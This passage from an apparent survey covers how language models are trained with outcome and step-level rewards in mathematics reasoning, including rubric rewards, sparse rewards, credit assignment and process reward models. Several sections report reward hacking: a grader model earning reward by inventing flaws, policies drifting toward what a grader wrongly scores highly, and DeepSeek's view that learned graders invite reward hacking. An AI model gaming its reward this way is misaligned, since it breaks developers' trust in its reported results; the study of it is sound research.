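Even in mathematics, correct answers become weaker evidence of sound reasoning as problems get harder. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual check of one model's answers to 100 competition-style questions. About 8% of the correct answers had faulty reasoning overall, but 30% did at the hardest of five levels, where the sample had only 20 questions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses school-type problems for which a program, rather than a person, can check all the written reasoning. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers on problems with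 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. Training for twice as long did not change the pattern.

### Miracle steps and a reward for sound reasoning

Mang and colleagues studied the effects of an outcome reward on harder problems and tried a replacement. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 9,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward. Their main measure was Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. An attempt succeeds under the standard version if its final answer is correct, and the verified version also requires sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, the model's verified Pass@1024 was 26.7%, which was 31.2 points below its standard score.

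Human annotators sorted the model's faulty solutions with correct answers into six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | After some confused steps, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
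| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The most common of these faults, forgetting to rule out division by zero, leaves a gap in an argument that may otherwise be sound. A miracle step is much worse because it gives no argument at the point where the solution most needs one.

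To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues collected the model's 64 most probable answers when it gave no reasoning. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They consider memorization a likely contributor because the answers would be hard to guess: AIME answers range from 0 to 999, and those in another of their benchmarks include formulas and functions. But educated guesses could easily put the correct answer among 64 candidates, and the evidence is only a correlation.

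The replacement reward uses a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, with instructions to make them fair to any valid method. A rubric may therefore require a proof that a shape is a square, but it may not require that the proof use side lengths. Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions, and a second 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce those scores. That model's score, scaled to between 0 and 1, replaced the outcome reward. The rest of the training setup stayed the same.

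Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, a difference of about 11 problems, and the gap between standard and verified scores narrowed to 21.3 points. Across the four benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the new model wrote longer solutions, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. On the problem with the reflections, for instance, its solution correctly derived the answer from the fact that two rounds cancel, then made a harmless arithmetic mistake while checking it.

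### Who judges the reasoning

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and determined which solutions counted as verified, so its errors could affect both the reward and the evaluation. Mang and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human annotators on about 860 solutions with correct answers. Gemini rejected 97% of the solutions that the annotators considered faulty, but it also rejected 93 that they considered sound, nearly a quarter of all its rejections. The verified scores are therefore probably too low for both models. Gemini rejected sound solutions at similar rates for the two, 17% for the rubric-trained model and 16% for the outcome-trained model.

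The improvement also looks smaller when judged by humans, who found faulty reasoning in 38% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers and 33% of the rubric-trained model's. Verified Pass@1024 requires only one sound solution in 1,024 attempts, so it can rise a great deal while the typical correct answer changes much less.

Other judges make more mistakes. Ren and colleagues used a panel of language models to look for shortcuts in solutions from eleven frontier models, and estimated that shortcuts produced between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers. Compared with expert labels, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in the expert-labeled sample, where about a third of the solutions used shortcuts. But if only 10% of solutions used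 shortcuts, the panel would flag about 21% at the same error rates. The false-alarm rate must vary, though, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

Giving the judge a worked solution may help it catch faulty reasoning. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on questions about images and on visual math problems, and estimated that 8.9% of the training rollouts had the right answer but faulty reasoning. In one, the model correctly counted four horses in a picture, but only because it missed one and counted a nonexistent one behind a fence. A judge given only the correct answer caught 50% of such rollouts, while one given a full worked solution caught 82%. The test favors the second judge, because Lu and colleagues built it from rollouts that their reward model had already rejected after seeing the full solution. A worked solution can also bias a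 judge against other valid methods.

A model that grades solutions can also give the right score for the wrong reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs and rewarded it for predicting experts' scores. The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score and inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average rating of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. However, the second grader provided the ratings for both training and measuring the improvement, so this is weaker evidence than an independent check by experts would be.

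### When faulty reasoning matters

Judging a model's reasoning takes a lot of resources and is sometimes unnecessary. One problem in the study by Ren and colleagues is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, looked for primes nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right, which is enough for anyone who just needs the factors.

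Uesato and colleagues likewise recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists. Their outcome-based version also needed far less human labeling, at one to four tokens per question compared with hundreds for the worked solutions.

A deeper objection is that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reaches its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks and measured how much its answers changed when they cut its reasoning short. On 19 tasks, the reasoning influenced the answers less after training than before. Where the reasoning after training had little influence and gave another model little information about the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Penalizing a bad step in such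 reasoning may improve the text without improving the answers.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Palod (2025) trained models from scratch on problems whose reasoning a program can check. Models trained on reasoning traces unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct traces. GRPO then improved the solutions without making the traces any more valid, which is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement that Wen and colleagues observed in a large pretrained model.

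Faulty reasoning matters when readers need the reasoning as well as the answer. A proof with a gap does not establish its result, and a pupil learns little from an explanation with a false step, such as the claim that there are two days in a day. Sound steps can also help to identify doubtful answers. When Uesato and colleagues let models decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for models trained on worked solutions, but only threefold for the outcome-based model.

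The evidence is less consistent on whether sound reasoning helps a model with new problems. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers and varied how many had faulty reasoning. Raising the share from zero to 30% lowered a visual mathematics score from 78.6 to 77.0 and made almost no difference on a test of perception. Mang and colleagues' rubric-trained model beat their outcome-trained one even when only final answers counted, but rubrics also give partial credit for unfinished work, which could explain some of the gain. Controlled experiments have also produced conflicting results. Valid traces substantially improved accuracy on unfamiliar problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, whereas Valmeekam and Palod found that the models trained on irrelevant traces generalized better.

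## Sparse rewards and the assignment of credit to steps

A checker that never makes a mistake still teaches a policy nothing about a task the policy never solves, because all the advantages in a failed GRPO group are zero. For a policy with success probability p and groups of G rollouts,

chance that the whole group fails = (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.01 and G = 8, the chance that every rollout in a group fails is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. About one group in thirteen contains a success, so the policy makes about 100 attempts for each group it can learn from. About 97% of the groups with a success contain exactly one. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38, so the update depends heavily on one attempt. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that such updates are noisy because there are no other successes to average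 out the peculiarities of that attempt.

The problem shrinks quickly once the policy has some success. *I-SDPO* (2026) reports that all 16 rollouts in a group fail 18.5% of the time when each has a success probability of p = 0.1, 2.8% at p = 0.2 and 0.3% at p = 0.3. The hard part is getting the first correct rollouts, and switching to a similar algorithm doesn't help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a task with no correct rollout contributes nothing under REINFORCE, GRPO or the paper's own method.

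Long tasks easily end up in this region. If a task has ten steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and no mistake can be repaired, the whole task succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With twenty such steps, it succeeds 1.2% of the time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns. If each turn had a 95% chance of success, an agent would complete 64 turns without an error less than 4% of the time.

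Real training sets contain many such tasks. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 32 attempts at each of the roughly 17,000 mathematics problems in a popular collection. The model found a correct answer to fewer than half of them. Some apparent failures occur because a tight length limit cuts off a solution before it reaches the answer.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems with no correct rollout. This is consistent with all-fail groups holding training back, but weaker models also fail more problems, so we can't infer the direction of causation from the correlation.

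### One score for every step

When a rollout does succeed, an outcome reward doesn't show which steps deserve the credit. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so training makes a pointless detour more probable along with the step that solved the problem. Zhang points out that in a failed rollout, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

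If the policy continues after a mistake in the ten-step task, and each later step still has a 0.8 chance of being right, a failed rollout contains 7.8 correct steps on average. Training lowers the probability of all of them.

Over enough rollouts, these errors cancel, and the outcome reward on average favors correct steps over wrong ones. A rollout in which one particular step is correct succeeds with probability 0.8⁹, or 13.4%, compared with 10.7% for all rollouts. Before division by the standard deviation, a correct step has an average advantage of about +0.027 and a wrong step about −0.107. A filler sentence that doesn't affect success has an average advantage of zero.

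The +0.027 signal is hard to detect because the reward of a single rollout has a standard deviation of about 0.34, nearly thirteen times as large. It takes about 160 rollouts just to bring the standard error down to the size of the signal. A reliable grade for the step itself would show whether it was right after one rollout.

### What many valid paths change

If each of the ten steps has five equally likely options, four of which work, the chance of success is still 11%, but there are now 4¹⁰, or about a million, valid paths. A sound checker accepts all of them, and a group of eight contains at least one success about 60% of the time. If only one stored path earns the reward, the chance of success falls to 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The policy is equally capable in both cases, but the second reward makes the task practically impossible to learn.

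Extra solutions help only to the extent that the policy produces them. If five routes have a probability of 0.01 each, accepting all five instead of just one reduces the share of all-fail groups from 92% to 66%. When successes are rare, chance also has more influence on which route the policy learns, because the first successful route sampled gets the large advantage.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

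Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the difference between how much data is needed with step rewards and with outcome rewards is fairly modest.

The idea resembles working out prices from receipts that show only totals. Suppose a task has two steps, a choice of a or b and then a choice of c or d, and the total reward is the sum of a reward for each. The records show 0.9 for a then c, 0.5 for a then d, and 0.6 for b then c. Replacing c with d costs 0.4 and replacing a with b costs 0.3, so b then d must earn 0.2, although nobody has tried it. (The individual rewards remain slightly ambiguous, because adding 0.1 to both first choices and subtracting it from both second choices changes no total. This doesn't affect which path is best.)

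The theorem concerns offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed collection of n rollouts and can't make new ones. It assumes that

- one fixed policy produced the rollouts independently;
- the total reward is the sum of a reward for each step, which depends only on the current state and the action taken there;
- the true reward function is one of N candidates that the learner considers.

The conversion itself is ordinary least squares. The learner picks the candidate whose step rewards, added up along each rollout, come closest to the recorded totals:

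r̂ = the candidate r that minimizes Σ over rollouts of (Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) − recorded total)²

Here sₕ is the state at step h and aₕ is the action. To use the result, the learner splits the records in two, fits r̂ on one half, and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other. The learner can then run any offline algorithm that requires step rewards.

How well this works for a new policy depends on coverage, meaning how well the records represent what the new policy would do. State-action coverage, C_sa, is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded policy did. Trajectory coverage makes the same comparison for whole paths instead of individual steps.

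The ratio for a single step can be much smaller than the ratio for the whole path. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, and the state is just the step number. The recorded policy chose at random, and the new one always makes the better choice. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for any single step, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for the whole path. With thirty steps, the step ratio is still 2 and the path ratio exceeds a billion.

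Researchers had generally expected learning from totals to depend on the second, much larger number. Jia and colleagues show that the first is enough. If H is the horizon (the number of steps), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating any policy's expected reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C_sa × log(N/δ) ÷ n)

Reducing this error to ε therefore takes a number of rollouts proportional to H³ × C_sa × log(N/δ) ÷ ε². Learning from true step rewards also takes on the order of C_sa ÷ ε² rollouts in the worst case. Outcome supervision is thus no harder statistically "up to polynomial factors in horizon", meaning that the number of extra rollouts it needs grows like a power of H, not exponentially.

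The main obstacle in the proof is that errors might cancel. A fitted reward could be too high for early steps and too low for late ones, match every recorded total, and still be badly wrong for a policy that combines the steps differently. The proof rules this out by assuming that the future depends only on the current state, so different beginnings that lead to a common state can be followed by any of the same endings. If the errors on those beginnings varied much, the errors on the totals would vary too, and the fit would be poor. When the fit is good, the errors before and after each common state must therefore be nearly constant. A new policy whose steps are well covered passes mostly through such states, so the error in its total reward stays small.

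*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) sharpens the result. With up to one unit of reward per step and good coverage, learning from totals takes about H⁴ ÷ ε² rollouts, and no method can do substantially better. The known lower bound with step rewards is H³ ÷ ε². The extra factor of H appears even in a task with one state per step and two actions, so it comes entirely from adding H rewards into one number.

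### How far the theorem reaches

A right-or-wrong score for a finished answer can be written as a sum of step rewards by giving the last step the whole reward and every other step zero. The last state must then contain enough of the history to determine whether the answer is right. In the 24 puzzle, the remaining numbers are enough, and different routes often lead to the same numbers.

In free-form text, the state is usually all the text written so far, so two rollouts share a state only if all their earlier tokens match. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. Step rewards have the same coverage problem, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but neither guarantee is very useful.

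Ren and Xie also prove that if a task gives reward only when every step is right, and the state does not record earlier mistakes, learning may take on the order of 2^H rollouts despite good coverage. With ten two-way choices, random data contain a perfect run about once in 1,024 attempts, and every other attempt gets zero reward. Adding "no mistakes so far" to the state would make the reward a sum over steps again, but random data would hardly ever reach the last step in that state, so coverage would be poor.

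The theorem also takes the records as given. If every recorded total is zero, the natural fit is zero for every step, which does not help a policy with almost no successes. The theorem concerns the number of rollouts rather than computing time, and searching the candidate rewards for the best fit may be impractical. It also assumes that the totals are correct, so if a reward rejects every solution by route B, least squares will assign little value to the steps of route B.

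The theorem also uses "process supervision" in a limited sense, since its step rewards are portions of the same total, not separate judgments of whether the reasoning is sound. The result therefore gives no reason to think an outcome reward will eliminate answers that are correct by luck.

Training with GRPO is online, since the policy generates new rollouts as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Its algorithm chooses which paths to explore while fitting step rewards and predictions of future reward together. The number of rollouts it needs grows as H³ ÷ ε² times a measure of how hard the environment is to cover. This is within about a factor of H of the number needed by a comparable method that receives step rewards. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards, as the offline conversion might suggest,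 can leave the learner stuck where it gathers no useful data.

The main algorithm behind this result involves an optimization that Chen and colleagues call computationally inefficient, although they have a simpler version for environments without randomness. They also construct a family of two-step tasks, with rewards that depend on d numerical features, in which step rewards allow learning in about d² ÷ ε² rollouts while outcome rewards require exponentially many in d. Step and outcome rewards are therefore not equivalent in general, even online, and the theory does not show that GRPO comes near the favorable bound.

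### Getting the first successes

The most direct remedy for sparse rewards is to sample more rollouts. If each rollout succeeds with probability 0.01, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 rollouts. At a probability of 0.001, it takes about 3,000. Many trainers instead discard the groups in which every rollout fails. This avoids useless updates, but Beliaev (2026) observes in *Max Out GRPO Signal* that it can't produce a correct rollout when the model has generated none.

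Qu and colleagues tried several ways of encouraging exploration on problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary training eventually produced some reward on about 6% of them. A bonus for more random output did not make more problems solvable, and the randomness grew uncontrollably. Rewarding groups of attempts for containing at least one success did worse than ordinary training, understandably, since that reward can also be earned only if an attempt succeeds.

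Mixing in easier problems, as a form of easy-to-hard curriculum, sped up early progress on the hard ones but led to a lower plateau than training on the hard ones alone. In a test with two problems, a closely related easy problem helped a little with the hard one, while an unrelated easy problem slowed learning considerably. The policy kept improving on the problem where it already earned rewards, which hindered learning on the one where it earned none.

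Starting the policy partway through a correct solution has worked better. In the ten-step task, a policy that starts at the last step succeeds 80% of the time, so the outcome reward alone gives it plenty of signal. Once it has mastered that step, training can start it one step earlier. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* that the search then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. Moving strictly backwards in stages barely beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because performance dropped at each change of stage. Mixing all the starting points gave an average gain of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks.

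Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, applied the idea to problems that a model almost never solves when it starts from the beginning. They took 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts, and kept sampling until the model had found one correct solution to each. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained the policy on the original problems and on versions that began with these partial solutions. Training adjusted the model only toward its own successful continuations, not toward the supplied text.

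The new method raised the share of 2025 AIME problems solved on a single attempt from 38.2% to 61.3%, with no partial solutions provided at test time. The best alternative, which first imitated the full solutions and then used reinforcement learning, scored about 12 points lower with the same amount of computation. On the training problems, the new method reached the same reward with about half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 64 in the ordinary method brought only slow improvement.

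Practice at continuing a partial solution can help a model that has to start from the beginning. Qu and colleagues, who supplied short openings of human solutions, suspect this is because models often go back over earlier steps while reasoning, and so learn about states they could reach unaided. When the researchers told the model not to repeat or revisit the supplied opening, it solved more problems with the opening but fewer without it.

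The right amount of help depends on the policy and changes as it learns. Beliaev adjusts the length of the supplied part during training to keep the success rate near 50%, where the contrast between successes and failures is greatest, then withdraws the help. With equal training computation, not counting the initial measurements of difficulty, this gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model 2.1 times the accuracy of plain GRPO on new problems of the same kind. For a model nearly three times as large, the figure was 1.6 times.

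Setlur and colleagues found some evidence against the worry that, on tasks with many valid solutions, a supplied opening will tie the policy to one route. On one problem, the model at first invoked the theorem suggested by the partial solutions nearly 90% of the time. During training it shifted from that theorem toward another that it had initially used in under 2% of attempts. This result comes from a single problem, with the theorems tracked by keywords, so it shows only that a policy can leave the supplied route. All these methods also need at least one correct solution to begin with.

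### Comparing rollouts from a shared state

A better starting point produces more successes but does not show which step caused them. One way to identify that step using only the final score is to compare rollouts that pass through the same intermediate state.

Suppose two rollouts in the 24 puzzle both begin with 6+4 = 10, which leaves 10, 3 and 2. One continues with 10−2 = 8 and 8×3 = 24, and the other with 10+3 = 13 and 13+2 = 15. Since they were in the same position after the first step, the difference in their results must come from what they did next. Treating the two second steps as a group gives 10−2 an advantage of +1 and 10+3 an advantage of −1.

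Group-in-group policy optimization, or GiGPO, builds this comparison into training. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, describe it, the advantage of an action has two parts:

advantage = rollout advantage + ω × step advantage

The rollout advantage is the usual comparison with other attempts at the same task. The step advantage compares the action's eventual reward with those of other actions taken from the same state, and ω sets its weight. The 6+4 in the losing rollout still receives the negative rollout advantage, but 10+3 gets an extra penalty.

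Exact matches are rare when the state includes free text or images. Li and colleagues, who train a model to use visual tools, therefore group actions whose tool outputs are similar. This yields larger groups, but the actions no longer need to start from the same state, so a difference in reward may reflect what happened earlier in the rollout. Their method outperformed standard algorithms on their tasks.

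Identical transcripts can come from different situations, for example if a database changed between two calls. Zhang proves that restoring the exact state and trying different actions gives an unbiased estimate of their effects, for a given way of continuing after the action. It can be impossible to tell from text records alone whether an action helped or hurt.

Shared states also don't solve the problem of sparse rewards. If every rollout through a state fails, the step advantages there are all zero, so the policy still needs either a successful rollout or scores for the steps themselves.

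## Grading the steps of a solution

Scores for individual steps can guide training even when every rollout in a group fails, because some failed rollouts contain better steps than others. These scores usually come from a process reward model, a language model trained to grade steps. Developers use such graders to choose the best of several finished solutions or to supply rewards during training. Graders are harder to rely on during training, because the policy keeps changing and can drift toward whatever the grader wrongly scores highly.

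### From steps to one score

To build a process reward model, developers split solutions into steps, label the steps, train a scorer on the labels and choose a rule for combining the scores.

Where a step begins and ends is partly arbitrary. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. In the 24 puzzle, 18+4+2 = 24 could be one step or two. If a long step contains one mistake, the whole step is labeled wrong.

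The scorer takes in the problem and the solution and outputs a probability r at the end of each step. If the step's label is y, usually 1 for good and 0 for bad, training reduces

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The rule for combining the scores matters more than it might seem. Here are three solutions to one problem:

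| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 steps at 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| B | 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| C | 11 steps at 0.99, one at 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 11.4 |

Each rule selects a different solution. The product estimates the probability that every step is right, but it falls with each extra step and so favors short solutions. The minimum does not take length into account. The sum selects C, even though C contains a step that is as likely to be wrong as right. Lightman and colleagues got their best results with the product, while *Math-Shepherd* uses the minimum. Reinforcement learning ordinarily adds up the rewards in a rollout, so using positive step scores directly as rewards amounts to using the sum, which the policy can increase by writing more steps.

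To isolate the effect of the rule, Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, applied the product and the geometric mean (which removes the effect of length) to the same scores for the same 32 solutions per problem. With a Qwen grader, the two rules selected different solutions on 121 of 500 school problems and 216 of 500 harder ones, but accuracy hardly changed. Both rules gave 447 correct answers on the school problems, and they gave 372 and 369 on the harder ones. Zheng also deleted a step from one solution and added the shortened copy to the pool. The selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by about 10 percentage points on average across seven graders but only 1 or 2 points with the Qwen grader.

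### Three questions about a step

A label can answer at least three different questions. Is the step valid? Can the task still be solved from here? Did the step raise the chance of success? Suppose a model solves the 24 puzzle half the time and can't take back a move:

| Step | Valid? | Still solvable? | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×3 = 18 | yes | yes | 0.5 → 0.75 | +0.25 |
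| 6+4 = 10 | yes | yes | 0.5 → 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10+3 = 13, after 6+4 = 10 | yes | no | 0.25 → 0 | −0.25 |
| 13+2 = 15, after 10+3 = 13 | yes | no | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| 6×3 = 17 | no | only through a second mistake | 0.5 → 0.125 | −0.375 |

The steps 6×3 and 6+4 are both valid and leave the puzzle solvable, so only grading by the change in the chance of success separates them. This method also gives zero to 13+2 = 15, because the attempt could no longer succeed by then.

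How much a step changes the chance of success depends partly on the solver that finishes the puzzle. A stronger solver that always finds (10−2)×3 doesn't lower its chance of success by starting with 6+4. Whether the step is valid and whether the puzzle can still be solved after it depend only on the task.

A solver writing in free text can also go back, so almost no position is final. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that some incorrect steps help because they rule out a branch of the search. For example, a model that writes "10+3 = 13 leaves 13 and 2, which can't make 24" has tried a losing move and can now rule it out.

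Some graders judge each step by several criteria. *GPRM* (2026) checks whether a step is logically and computationally correct, whether it still helps solve the problem, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. The last check requires the rest of the solution, so to grade a step in the middle of a search, a system has to finish the solution first.

### Human labels and *Let's Verify Step by Step*

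Human judgment is the most direct source of labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Under the labeling instructions, a step was positive only if it was correct and moved toward the solution, and a correct step that made no progress was neutral. In an early phase, labelers built solutions step by step, and many attempts got stuck in long runs of reasonable-sounding neutral steps.

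Lightman and colleagues gave labelers the final answer but no worked solution to avoid biasing them toward one path, which is sensible for tasks with many valid paths. Labelers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers mostly chose solutions that the current grader scored highly despite their wrong answers, because the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each.

To test their process-trained grader, Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The grader chose one solution per problem, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. An outcome-trained grader did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process-trained grader chose a right answer for 72.9% of questions and the outcome-trained grader for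 63.8%, while the most common answer was right for 61.3%.

The two large graders had different training data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to step labels alone. The outcome-trained grader was trained on a set about ten times larger, drawn at random, while PRM800K consists mostly of convincing but wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process grader supplied labels in place of humans. They trained small graders on identical solutions with three kinds of supervision: step labels from the large grader, the large grader's labels for whole solutions, and a check of the final answer. The graders trained on step labels were clearly the best at choosing among 500 solutions.

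Lightman and colleagues were unsure whether final-answer checks or the large grader's verdicts were the fairer outcome baseline. Checking final answers is the purer form of outcome supervision, but it rewards right answers with bad reasoning, a problem they thought MATH exaggerates. They preferred the large grader's verdicts but encouraged readers to draw their own conclusions. Those verdicts worked noticeably better than final-answer checks, so using them as the baseline makes the advantage of step labels smaller.

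In all of these experiments, the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, and the grader only chose among its outputs. The 78.2% result is therefore evidence that training a grader on step labels makes it better at selecting solutions, at least in mathematics with models of that period. It does not show that step scores make a better reward for reinforcement learning.

### Labels from sampled continuations

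Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* replaced the labelers with a model that finishes the solution eight times from each step. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, so a step with 6 successes out of 8 gets 0.75. The "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so the same step gets 1. The published grader used hard labels because they fit more easily into standard training software.

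With only eight samples, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.15 if the true chance of success is 0.75. Hard labels are also lenient, because a step with only a 10% chance of success gets a 1 more than half the time (1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%). In the 24 puzzle, the false step 6×3 = 17 would get a 1 if a single continuation made a second mistake that canceled the first.

Labeling every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using binary search to find only the first error. If continuations from the middle step succeed, the error must come later, and if they all fail, it must come earlier. Halving the range each time locates the error in about four tests instead of sixteen.

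*Math-Shepherd* tested its grader in reinforcement learning. Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with step rewards raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for rewards from an outcome-trained grader. On GSM8K, the school problems, step rewards raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for outcome rewards. The gains over outcome rewards are modest, and the outcome rewards came from a trained model's predictions rather than a direct check of the answer.

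Continuation labels suit tasks with many valid routes because they don't compare a step with any stored solution. An unusual step scores well as long as the sampling model can finish from it. But a valid step can score badly if the model rarely finishes from it. One solution to a harder puzzle, making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, is 8÷(3−8÷3), which begins with 8÷3 and passes through fractions. If the sampling model completes this route only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the step then gets a zero although it is valid. A model that is good at repairing mistakes causes the opposite problem, because it can finish correctly from a wrong step and so make that step look right.

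*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares graders on ProcessBench, a test in which a grader must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 score balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels scored 28.9, and one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Some of the gap arises because ProcessBench tests whether steps are valid, while *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels estimate whether a correct answer can be reached from each step.

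### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without a step grader

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers tried process reward models and dropped them. They trained its first version, R1-Zero, using only fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so large gains were possible without step grades.

DeepSeek gives three reasons for its decision:

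- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labeling doesn't scale.
- A learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training process.

The discussion gives no measurements, and "inevitably" is a strong word for a finding from one company's experiments. DeepSeek grants that process reward models are good at reranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but concludes that these advantages were small compared with the extra computation in large-scale training. It also cautions that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

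DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human-written reasoning because it suspected that human patterns would limit exploration. Besides making mistakes, a grader that learned from human judgments of familiar solutions could similarly limit exploration through the reward.

### Implicit rewards and PRIME

Cui and colleagues raise much the same objections and propose a way around them, called PRIME. It grades tokens, so nobody has to define a step, and it learns only from outcomes, so nobody has to label one. The grader is a second language model, and its reward for a token is

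r(token t) = β × log [π_φ(token t | task, earlier tokens) ÷ π_ref(token t | task, earlier tokens)]

Here π_φ is the probability the grader assigns to the token, π_ref is the probability a reference model assigns to it, and β is a scaling factor, 0.05 in PRIME. If the grader gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the reward is about −0.069.

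To train the grader, PRIME adds up the rewards for all the tokens in a rollout, converts the total into a probability that the rollout is correct, and applies the loss given earlier, with the outcome as the label y. The grader can only predict outcomes well by raising the probability of tokens typical of correct rollouts and lowering the probability of those typical of wrong ones. This is like working out the prices of items from receipt totals, since each token's reward is a portion of a total. The running total estimates how well the rollout is going, so a token's reward corresponds most closely to the third question, whether the token improved the rollout's prospects.

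The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which also tried adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels and found no further improvement. PRIME brings it into the training loop:

1. The policy makes four attempts at each of 256 problems.
2. A rule-based checker marks the answers, or the share of tests passed for programs.
3. The grader learns from those marks.
4. The policy learns from the token rewards and the outcome rewards together.

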